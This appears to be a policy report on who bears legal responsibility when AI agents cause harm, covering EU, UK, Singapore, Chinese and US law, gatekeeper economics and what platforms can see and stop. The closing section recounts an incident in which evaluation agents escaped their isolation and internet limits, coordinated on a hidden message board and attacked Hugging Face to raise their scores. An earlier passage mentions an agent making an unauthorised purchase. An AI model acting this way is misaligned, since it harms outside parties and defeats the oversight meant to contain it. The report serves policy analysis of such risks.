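The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure, and supply security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

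These rules cover a toolmaker that sells a connector as software for customers to install. They may not cover one that runs the same connector on its own server, because the Act applies to remote services only where they form part of a product. The bookkeeping firm's connector runs on its maker's server, so the rules may not cover it. This gap is odd because the firm can't inspect a remote connector at all.

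Most registries probably fall outside the Act too. Under the Act's recitals, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager doesn't count as putting it on the market. But a commercial marketplace could count as a distributor. It would then have to check that the manufacturer had completed the required paperwork, and stop supplying any product it had reason to think broke the rules. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software have lighter duties or none.

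The revised Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation, applies to products released after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Marketplaces have a reason to know who their publishers are, because a marketplace can become liable in the maker's place if it leads consumers to think it supplies the product itself and then fails to name a responsible company within a month of a request.

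The Directive is much less useful for the harms that agents most often threaten to cause in business. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A family could have a claim if a defective agent deleted their photographs, but they would have to rely on other law if it paid a fraudster.

For registries, the most relevant EU law may be the Digital Services Act, which governs services that store information for their users. It was written with social networks and online shops in mind, so how it applies to tool registries is partly inference. A public registry stores descriptions that toolmakers submit, so it looks like a hosting service. If it is one, it would have to provide a way to report illegal listings, and it would risk liability if it knew about one and failed to act quickly. A listing for a connector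 that steals data would very likely be illegal. But the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post, so a registry can wait for reports.

Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders have stricter duties. They must collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details, and make an effort to check them. They must also randomly check products against official databases of illegal products, and warn recent buyers if they discover that a product was illegal. These duties resemble some of those Bouzoukas proposes for agent extensions, but most small companies are exempt and only consumers are protected. The duties would not apply to a registry of free tools for developers, or protect a bookkeeping firm looking for a payment connector. The Digital Services Act does not require a marketplace to record what an extension did or to be able to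 switch it off.

### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Four regulators, covering competition, finance, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. That law puts much of the responsibility on whoever deploys an agent. Consumer law binds the trader that deals with the customer, and data protection law falls mainly on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

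British regulators have also begun to address suppliers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. A week later, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Expectations aren't statutory duties, and the FCA has far more power over the firms it authorises than over their suppliers. The Treasury can bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it as critical to the financial system, but that power is meant for suppliers whose failure would threaten financial stability.

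Singapore has gone further in describing what everyone in the chain should do, but its guidance is voluntary. The first version of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. Organisations remain answerable for the actions of the agents they deploy. The framework later recognised platform providers as a separate group, which gave them guidance to follow but no new legal duty.

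China already uses distributors to enforce some of its AI rules. Its 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, require app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessments and official filings, and to take action against those that break the rules. Its 2025 labelling measures require app stores to ask whether an app generates content with AI and to check its arrangements for labelling that content. These duties concern what AI services publish. Neither instrument sets duties for agent platforms over the actions their agents take through tools, such as bank transfers.

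### Consumer law and Section 230 in the United States

American law has no counterpart to the AI Act's three roles. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on large developers of advanced models, so they don't cover a platform that only runs other companies' models. The AI AGENT Act is still a bill. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for harm agents cause to consumers as "wide open".

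The broadest existing law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A platform that advertised an approval step its product didn't have would be deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) suggests how this might apply to a hosted platform. Neovi ran a website on which users could create and send cheques. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts, and Neovi hadn't properly verified that users controlled the accounts they named. A federal appeals court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice, although others had committed the frauds, because it had created and delivered the cheques itself. A hosted platform that executes transfers is in a somewhat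 similar position. But Neovi had reason to know of fraud on a very large scale, unlike a platform with one forged invoice in its logs.

Registries have a stronger defence, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. *Diep v. Apple* (2024) is probably the closest precedent. The plaintiffs lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app they had downloaded from Apple's App Store. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Apple's decision to distribute the app, but not claims over Apple's own statements about the store's safety, which failed for lack of detail. A tool registry that listed a malicious connector could make much the same defence, unless it had promised that its listings were safe.

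Section 230 applies less clearly to a hosted platform. The bookkeeping firm's complaint would concern a transfer the platform carried out, not something it published. The platform might also have helped produce the model's request, in which case the request wouldn't be purely someone else's information. Even without the immunity, the firm would still need to show that the platform owed it a duty of care, and American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss.

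### The bookkeeping firm under EU and US law

Suppose the bookkeeping firm is in France and its agent pays the forged invoice. No EU law specifically requires the platform to check the supplier's account number, but since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. The warning may reach only the software that requested the transfer, so it helps if the firm has told its agent to stop when it receives one.

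If the firm is in Ohio, it has less protection. The Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted to govern bank transfers between businesses, generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number even if the name is wrong, unless the bank knows that the name and number belong to different people. The firm authorised its agent to pay, so the firm or its client will probably bear the loss if nobody can recover the money from the fraudster.

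If the connector is malicious and leaks the French firm's invoices, the law protects any personal data in them better than confidential prices and contract terms. The firm must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that personal data has leaked. The platform must secure the personal data it handles for the firm and tell the firm about any breach of the platform's own systems, but this leak happens on the toolmaker's server. These duties don't apply to a leak of only prices and contract terms. Under the Digital Services Act, the registry would have to respond to a report about the connector. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect the registry even if it had listed the connector carelessly.

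The bookkeeping firm may be dishonest. In both jurisdictions, banks must check for money laundering, and in the EU outside accountants must too. The accountant with that duty may be the person paying the fake invoices. Running the agent doesn't by itself give the platform the same duty, so it need not verify who owns the firm or question its payments. The platform could face criminal liability for knowingly helping the fraud, but because that liability depends on knowledge, it has little reason to look closely.

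Several kinds of harm therefore have no matching duty on a platform or registry to prevent them, beyond general prohibitions on unfair conduct:

- money lost when an ordinary agent pays the wrong person;
- fraud by the platform's own customer against third parties;
- leaks of business secrets through a tool that the customer chose;
- continuing harm from a tool after its removal from a registry.

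The position is similar for an agent that breaks out of its intended limits and attacks someone else's computers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, and to test their models with tools attached. A platform that runs an agent on a smaller model has no equivalent commitment, even if it gives the agent a command line and internet access.

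## When does it make sense to hold an intermediary responsible?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically requiring a hosted platform to stop an ordinary agent from paying the wrong person. The lack of a law doesn't by itself justify a new duty, because someone else may be able to prevent the payment more cheaply, or the duty may cost honest users more than the fraud does. Lawyers and economists have debated such duties for decades, mostly for accountants, employers and internet providers, and much of their reasoning applies to agent platforms.

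### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries but might have prevented it. Kraakman, a legal scholar, used "gatekeeper" for a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who won't sign off false accounts is a typical case. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for imposing such a duty. In paraphrase, they are:

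1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers' own incentives to police it are missing or inadequate.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, because a duty to be suspicious strains a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

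There is more reason to hold a platform responsible when the wrongdoer is hard to reach. Penalties do little to deter a stranger who emails a forged invoice from abroad. A dishonest bookkeeping firm has an address and clients who can sue it, so there is less need to make the platform answer for the firm's conduct. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that the case for liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders whose risk doesn't depend on using the platform, because the market gives the platform little reason to protect them. After a fraud, a bookkeeping firm that uses the platform can take its business elsewhere, but the firm's unpaid supplier was never a customer and has no business to withdraw.

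The requirement about market alternatives is much harder to meet. Listed companies must be audited, but anyone can run an agent without a platform's permission. A business that wants protection from forged invoices has no reason to leave a platform that checks for them, but a criminal does. The same duty could therefore meet Kraakman's test for accidents and frauds by outsiders but fail it for deliberate misuse. Zittrain describes a similar failure with file-sharing. Grokster lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of software like Grokster's, because the newest programs often had no central service to shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask them to make programs that could be recalled or altered after installation. For agents, the equivalent would be the developers of frameworks.

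How hard it is for a gatekeeper to detect misconduct depends on its legal duties. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test, and chaperones, who supervise a client over time. A platform acts as a bouncer when it checks a customer's identity at sign-up, and as a chaperone when it judges whether each invoice is genuine. Chaperones need to know their clients' affairs as an accountant does. The platform has a continuing relationship with the firm but does not know who the firm's suppliers are.

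Even a duty that meets all four conditions has to be better than the alternatives, which is difficult to establish. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that gatekeeper liability supplements the liability of wrongdoers and their companies, and that it is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than other regimes would.

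### The cheapest avoider

Economists make this comparison with a principle that Spier and Van Loo trace to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work in the early 1970s: liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That is usually the wrongdoer, since a forger can avoid the harm at no cost by not forging. But an anonymous or penniless forger won't pay damages, so the threat of damages doesn't deter him. Liability should then fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply among those the law can reach.

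For the agent that pays invoices, the cheapest avoider depends on the harm. The bookkeeping firm is probably the cheapest avoider of the forged invoice, because it knows its suppliers and sets the agent's permissions. For a malicious connector, it could be the registry. Suppose 5,000 firms install the connector and each would spend $500 inspecting it, for a total of $2.5 million. A single inspection by the registry could replace all of these for $5,000, provided that the connector's maker didn't change it afterwards. It is difficult to justify making platforms answer for everything their customers' agents do on this principle alone.

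The law doesn't always need to identify the cheapest avoider, because the parties can sometimes assign responsibility by contract. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) gives the example of a shop and its delivery driver. Their employment contract will put responsibility on the right party, whatever the law provides, if victims can identify the driver, the driver can afford to pay for accidents, and the driver and the shop can bargain easily. Liability for the shop matters when one of those conditions fails. The bookkeeping firm and the platform already have a contract, so in principle the firm could pay the platform to check transfers or to bear the losses from bad ones. The firm's clients and suppliers have no contract with the platform, so a legal duty is easier to justify for their losses.

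Lichtman and Posner applied this reasoning to internet service providers. They argued that providers should bear some responsibility for the viruses and worms their subscribers spread. People who wrote malicious code were hard to trace and could never pay for damage that ran into billions of dollars. A provider controlled its subscribers' access to the internet and could notice a sudden change in their traffic, much as a bank notices unusual spending on a card. A hosted platform has even more direct control, because it carries out an agent's tool calls itself.

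Critics of provider liability expected providers to overreact. Neal Katyal, a law professor, argued that a provider earns so little from any one risky subscriber that liability would lead it to purge such people. As Lichtman and Posner summarise it, *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani 2002) raised a similar worry, that providers don't capture the full value of the conduct they would have to police. Lichtman and Posner reply that this is true of sellers in most competitive markets. They think the difficulty is that a subscriber also benefits other people, such as online merchants and friends, and the provider can't charge them for it. Restaurants also bring customers to neighbouring shops, but they still have to follow the health code. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidise access. They add that viruses also drive people offline, and do so less selectively than a cautious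 provider would.

The reply identifies the problem better than the critics do, but its remedy requires a legislature to enact a subsidy along with the duty. Neither Bouzoukas's marketplace duties nor the AI AGENT Act includes a subsidy. Lichtman and Posner also accept that control isn't always enough to justify liability. A telephone company could deter crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but doing so would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls.

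Courts are much less sympathetic to companies that choose not to have control. If a company could escape liability by arranging its business so that it couldn't see or stop wrongdoing, the law would reward it for doing so. This matters for agent platforms that let customers run tools on their own machines. Such an arrangement can protect the customer's data, but it can also hide harmful actions from the platform, so a court couldn't tell from the design alone why the platform adopted it.

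### Strict liability, reasonable care and notice

Lichtman and Posner left open what kind of liability providers should face. Three rules are common, and a platform would respond differently to each.

| Rule | When the platform pays | What the rule encourages | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Its service led to the harm, however careful it was | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | The platform drops useful but risky customers |
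| Reasonable care (negligence) | Its precautions fell below a standard set by a court or regulator | Meeting the standard and keeping proof | Nobody knows in advance what the standard requires |
| Duty to act on notice | It received a credible warning and didn't act | Fast responses to complaints | The platform removes whatever attracts a complaint and looks for nothing itself |

Spier and Van Loo use an example to show how strict liability can lead to excessive blocking. A bad actor's content is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 30 and causes 40 in harm to others, so society gains 5 if the content stays up. A platform that had to pay for all the harm would lose 10 by keeping the content, so it would remove it. If damages equalled the harm minus the users' benefit, or 25, the platform would make 5 and leave the content up. If the platform earned only 10, the content would do more harm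 than good, and the platform would remove it under either measure of damages.

Courts would struggle to calculate such damages for an agent because they would need to know what it was worth to everyone who benefited, including suppliers who were paid on time. A platform can solve part of the problem through its prices. If it earns $300 a year from the bookkeeping firm and expects to pay $400 a year for the agent's mistakes, it could drop the firm. But if the agent saves the firm thousands of dollars, both would prefer a higher fee. Excessive blocking is more likely where the platform can't tell safe customers from risky ones, or where much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the platform.

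A duty of reasonable care puts less pressure on the platform to drop customers than strict liability does, because a careful platform doesn't owe damages. In theory it leads to the same precautions if courts set the standard and the damages correctly. Spier and Van Loo think it suits most situations and would keep strict liability for services that act as a conduit for extreme dangers, such as child sexual abuse material. They acknowledge a competing economic model, by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang, in which both rules can make platforms remove too much. For agents, a court would also have to decide what a reasonable platform does while the technology is changing quickly. Strict liability avoids that inquiry but invites more lawsuits, which are expensive. Studies that Spier and Van Loo cite suggest that victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay out. Given the expense,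 a bookkeeping firm that lost $4,000 might not sue under either rule.

The standard of care can also discourage care if courts base it on what a company already does. In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor because it believed that CompuServe didn't screen what users uploaded. Four years later another court held Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because Prodigy screened its message boards. That decision, which Congress has since overridden, gave other companies a reason to stop screening. Spier and Van Loo would instead base the standard on what a platform has the technical and financial capacity to prevent. Under that test, an agent platform couldn't defend itself by saying that it hadn't read its logs.

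A duty to act on notice is the lightest of the three, and it works best against repeated harm. If one firm reports that a connector leaks invoices, the registry can remove the listing and the platform can block the connector for everyone else. The duty does nothing for the first victim, and it encourages platforms to act on accusations without checking them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court reasoned that a service liable for leaving a message up, but not for taking it down, would tend to remove reported messages whether or not they were defamatory. A toolmaker could exploit the same incentive by falsely reporting a rival's payment connector as malicious.

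Spier and Van Loo suggest requiring platforms to give notice and an appeal before they remove a user, and note that credit card companies must already follow procedures for investigating consumers' complaints. Such safeguards matter more as private firms take on more policing. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) warns that badly designed duties would give these firms broad, unaccountable authority.

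Some harm will occur even when everyone has taken reasonable care. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recalls that OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against this. A negligence rule might give such a victim nothing. Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. One is immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and the other is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly. A no-fault scheme pays victims who would get nothing under negligence law, but it gives platforms little reason to prevent harm unless those with worse records pay more into it.

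The fear that any liability stops innovation has mixed support. In a 1993 study described by Spier and Van Loo, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that at low to moderate levels of liability, manufacturers spent more on research as the risk of liability rose. At high levels, they spent less.

### How much harm would a duty prevent?

Whichever rule applies, the rough calculation behind the chokepoint argument gives the harm that a blocking duty prevents:

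reduction in harm = *s* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

As before, *s* is the platforms' share of harmful activity and *d* is the fraction of it they stop. The fraction of blocked activity that reappears elsewhere, earlier called *m*, is now *r*. The values below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for agents.

| What changes | *s* | *d* | *r* | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
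| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |
| All harmful activity uses the platforms | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Half as much of it does | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Detection is very good | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 43% |
| Detection is poor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Nothing reappears | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Most of it reappears | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |

From these starting values, better detection could help most, since the platforms already carry most of the harmful activity. But the three quantities affect one another. If stricter screening raised *d* from 0.5 to 0.7 but drove away enough users to raise *r* from 0.4 to 0.6, the reduction would fall from 24 to about 22 per cent. Payment processors and domain registrars, which have faced similar duties, offer some evidence on how much blocked activity reappears.

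A duty can also prevent much more of one kind of harm than another, which an average value of *r* does not show. Suppose that half the harm comes from accidents and outside frauds against honest businesses, which rarely move to another route (*r* = 0.1), and half from criminals running their own agents, who usually do (*r* = 0.7). The average is still 0.4 and the total reduction still 24 per cent, but the duty prevents 36 per cent of the first kind of harm and only 12 per cent of the second. It would therefore disappoint a legislator worried mainly about criminals, even though it looks fairly effective overall.

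The formula doesn't count wrongdoing deterred by the risk of being identified, so it understates what logs and customer checks can do. It also leaves out the losses from blocking harmless agents.

### The false-alarm problem

When harmful agents are rare, even an accurate screen can flag far more harmless agents than harmful ones. Suppose a platform has a million agents, of which 100 are harmful, and its screen catches 99 per cent of harmful agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous. The screen would flag 99 harmful agents and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged agents would be harmful. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless agent in 10,000.

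If the platform halted every flagged agent automatically, it would stop about 101 harmless agents for each harmful one. That is worthwhile only if a harmful agent does more than 101 times as much damage as a mistaken halt. If a mistaken halt cost a business $200 in late payments and staff time, automatic halting would make sense against agents that each do more than about $20,000 of damage. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers would easily do that much damage, but one that pays a single forged $4,000 invoice would not. A platform under strict liability might halt every flagged agent anyway, because it would pay for the harmful agents it missed while its customers bore most of the cost of mistaken halts.

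An intermediary's first response to a flag could instead be one that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Lichtman and Posner imagined that an internet provider noticing suspicious traffic could keep a record for investigators, telephone the subscriber to ask whether he was using his computer, or slow the connection before cutting it off. An agent platform could similarly hold one transfer while the agent carried on with its other work, or stop the agent from adding new payees until someone had reviewed the flag.

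A second check greatly improves the odds if it is independent of the first. Running the 10,098 flagged agents through another screen of the same accuracy would leave about 98 harmful agents and 100 harmless ones. But two AI models reading the same forged invoice are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A phone call to the supplier is a better second check because it brings in new information. People can review only a limited number of flags. At 15 minutes each, 10,098 flags would take one person about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. A platform that screened all its agents every day would need hundreds of reviewers, and one that screened each tool call separately could face far more flags.

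Some checks can happen before an agent starts work. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a dispute over whether an online service may refuse a customer's agent. If the service can refuse any agent, users and agent builders invest too little, because it can shut them out after they have spent the money. If it must admit every agent, builders invest too little in safety. As a compromise, the service must admit agents certified to meet verifiable standards on matters such as authorisation and auditing, and may refuse the rest. An agent platform could apply certification to risky permissions, so that a certified payment agent faced fewer interruptions than an unknown one. Certification doesn't show that a particular invoice is genuine, though, so some checks would still have to happen at the moment of payment.

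When a platform uses a graduated check, it also has to ask the right person. Asking the bookkeeping firm to confirm a transfer works well against an outside forger, but if the firm itself is stealing from its clients, the platform would have to ask the client or rely on the bank. Some actions leave no time to ask anyone. If an agent appears to be breaking into another company's computers, the platform has good reason to halt it at once and hear the customer's appeal afterwards, even though the flag may well be wrong.

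## How few are the platforms, and what can they see and stop?

The chokepoint argument assumes that there are far fewer agent platforms than deployers, and that platform operators see more of agents' activity than model developers do. The first assumption is almost certainly true, though it helps the argument less than it might seem. The second holds fairly well for hosted platforms but hardly at all for frameworks and registries.

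### How many platforms are there?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products publicly available on 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, and five operate a web browser. The other 13 automate work inside businesses. Eight of these, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce and Zapier, give customers a visual editor for building their own agents, so they are the clearest examples of agent platforms in the Index.

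Staufer and colleagues selected their 30 products from 95 candidates, and the market is larger still. They kept general-purpose products that need no programming and that met at least one test of prominence, such as heavy search interest or a developer worth at least $1 billion. They left out frameworks and agents built for a single trade. AIAgentsList.com, one of the directories they consulted, lists more than 600 products under a looser definition of an agent. The number of platforms could therefore be a few dozen or several hundred, depending on the definition a legislator chose.

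Either figure is far smaller than the number of deployers. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62 per cent of 1,993 respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and "experimenting" may mean one pilot project. But even if the true rate were a tenth of that, there would still be many times more deployers than platforms.

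A count of platforms doesn't show how concentrated their use is. If 30 platforms had equal shares, the largest five would account for 17 per cent of the activity, but in a lopsided market they might account for 90 per cent. The Index doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because its tests of prominence don't measure use. A company worth $1 billion qualifies even if hardly anyone runs its agent. A good figure would require operators' records of agent runs, or a survey of what a representative sample of builders use in production. The rough calculation of harm prevented needs the platforms' share of *harmful* activity, which is even harder to obtain and may differ from their share of all activity, because criminals may not choose the same platforms as everyone else.

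Frameworks are harder to count because download figures are as unreliable for them as for MCP, and a star on GitHub, the code-sharing site, shows little more than that someone bookmarked the project. Seven of the 30 products in the Index also have open-source frameworks or harnesses, which other people can copy and run without the company seeing.

Registry counts are easy to misread. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) studied Agentverse, Fetch.ai's agent-hosting platform, and put the number of agents in its registry at over 36,000 in early 2026. The figure comes from an outside aggregator because the platform's own search stops at 10,000 results. It counts registrations, which may include agents that nobody has run for months. The number of registries can also mislead, because other catalogues can copy the official MCP Registry's entries. New catalogues can therefore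 appear without any new tools, and a tool removed from the official registry may survive in the copies.

Use of agent platforms may become more concentrated. Dey and Viradecha name Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the established cloud companies with agent platforms, and businesses may well buy agent hosting where they already buy computing. This is a guess about the market, and a law based on it would need a way to check whether use is becoming more concentrated.

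Model developers are more concentrated than platform operators for now. Most products in the Index rely mainly on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The case for platforms as a point of control therefore has to rest on what their operators can see and do.

### What does each party see?

The table shows what each party typically learns when an agent does a piece of work, assuming a separate company fills each role.

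| Party | Customer's identity | Goal | Tool calls | Credentials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The account holder, which may be a platform | Whatever the prompt contains | Those its model requests, with the results sent back | Usually none, unless they appear in the text | What the tool reports |
| Hosted platform | The paying business, but seldom that business's clients | The task and the settings | Requests, execution and results | Often stores them | What the tool reports, over many runs |
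| Framework maker | Nothing by default | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tool registry | The publisher, and sometimes who downloads | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Complaints |
| Tool operator | Whoever owns the login | Only what the call implies | Calls to its own tool | Those for its own tool | What its tool actually did |

The first two rows differ less than the chokepoint argument implies. Each request to the model carries the results of earlier tool calls, so the model developer receives nearly everything the platform knows about the bookkeeping firm's payment. The platform also has the firm's billing details, its bank login, its record of earlier payments and the settings that let the agent pay without approval. The developer may not know the firm exists, because a platform can buy access to the model for thousands of customers through a single account.

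A model developer also sees things that no platform can. Suppose a fraudster runs two agents on each of ten platforms, all using the same model. Each platform has two slightly odd customers. The developer has all 20 conversations and might notice that they use the same wording, if its systems compare traffic from different accounts. But it would lose sight of any agent that switched to a competitor's model, and nine of the 30 products in the Index let users choose among providers.

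Hosted platforms can't see everything either. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which a customer will use an agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. None of the companies they compare has much control over what happens inside an external tool. When the tools run on the customer's own machines, as Anthropic now permits, the platform sees the call and the result but can't verify what the tool did.

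The tool operator has the clearest view of an action's outcome but knows the least about its goal. The company behind the payment connector knows that $4,000 went to a particular account, but it never receives the email that prompted the transfer, because under MCP the full conversation stays with the host. If the connector were a program that the firm had downloaded to its own computer, the connector's maker would normally see nothing.

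A registry operator that also stores a tool's code may know how often people fetch the tool. But it can't tell whether a popular payment connector is stealing from its users until somebody complains.

### What may an operator look at?

A platform that can access a log isn't always allowed to read it. Under EU data protection law, a platform that handles personal data for a customer must normally follow that customer's instructions. If it searched that data for signs of crime on its own initiative, it could become legally responsible for the search and need its own legal justification. A law requiring platforms to monitor could provide that justification, but it would have to specify clearly what they should look for.

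Monitoring can also expose confidential business information. A law firm may refuse to use a platform whose staff can read its clients' files, and a manufacturer won't want a software supplier to learn its prices. Operators can reduce the intrusion by having software check the traffic, with a person reading only what it flags, and by deleting logs after a fixed period. Both measures leave less for an investigator to find, especially when a fraud is discovered only after several months.

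Collecting less data is another way to protect customers, but it weakens detection. An operator that kept only tool names and call times would know that the bookkeeping firm's agent made 40 payments on Friday. It would not have the account numbers, which are the only sign of the forged invoice.

### Who can intervene?

Platform operators, model developers and tool operators can all refuse a customer, but the platform can do so most precisely if its records identify the right business. A model developer that closed a platform's account to stop one dishonest bookkeeper would also cut off the platform's other customers from its models. If the platform offers other developers' models, the bookkeeper could switch to one of those.

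Deleting a registry listing affects only future users, so a registry cannot stop a connector already in use. A hosted platform can block the connector for all its customers at once. The tool operator can switch it off for everyone, but is unlikely to do so if the operator is at fault. Platforms probably have more control over the connectors they build themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that many platforms promote their own connectors over open MCP servers, although 20 of the 30 products support MCP.

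Platforms often leave it to customers to restrict what agents can do. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but customers can let an agent that starts automatically work in the background without approval. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules. This makes commercial sense because the customer knows which actions are routine. It also means that a platform may be technically able to impose minimum safeguards on all customers but choose not to.

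The Index's findings on stopping an agent mid-task are more discouraging. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way for users to pause or stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no such documentation for four products that act on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop all of the customer's agents or withdraw the deployment. A company that runs the servers can always shut them down, but an operator with no finer control will hesitate to interrupt a thousand legitimate jobs because of one suspicious agent. Agentverse shows that finer control is possible. Its customers can start and stop individual agents and retrieve their logs, though the logs cover only a recent period and customers can't search them.

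Only the organisation that issued a credential can fully revoke it. A platform can delete its copy of a firm's bank login, but a thief who has already copied the login can keep using it until the bank revokes it. Agentverse stores secrets for a whole account, so a customer who withdrew one from a misbehaving agent would probably also withdraw it from the account's other agents.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face?

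The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented test of whether visibility leads to action. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards so that they wouldn't hide the models' abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Some then attacked Hugging Face to try to improve their scores.

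METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the operation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The board was inside a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents.

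The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn how much it mattered |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Agents scanning the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
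| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Agents had taken control of the package store, which had crashed | Took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its production systems | Cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, using an unknown model | Published its findings |
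| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring system | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began an investigation |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion by then. The sightings in May and June became public in August. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what the message board meant for containment when it restarted the tests. METR's terms of reference excluded OpenAI's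 safeguards and internal investigation, so the account of who knew what inside OpenAI depends on OpenAI's own word.

OpenAI was the model developer, the platform operator and the deployer, and it also ran the package store. It had the prompts, the tool calls and the models' written reasoning, a more complete view than any outside platform would have of a customer's agents. Yet eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. The people who saw the early signs did not decide whether to restart the tests. A law that only required platforms to keep logs would not have changed this.

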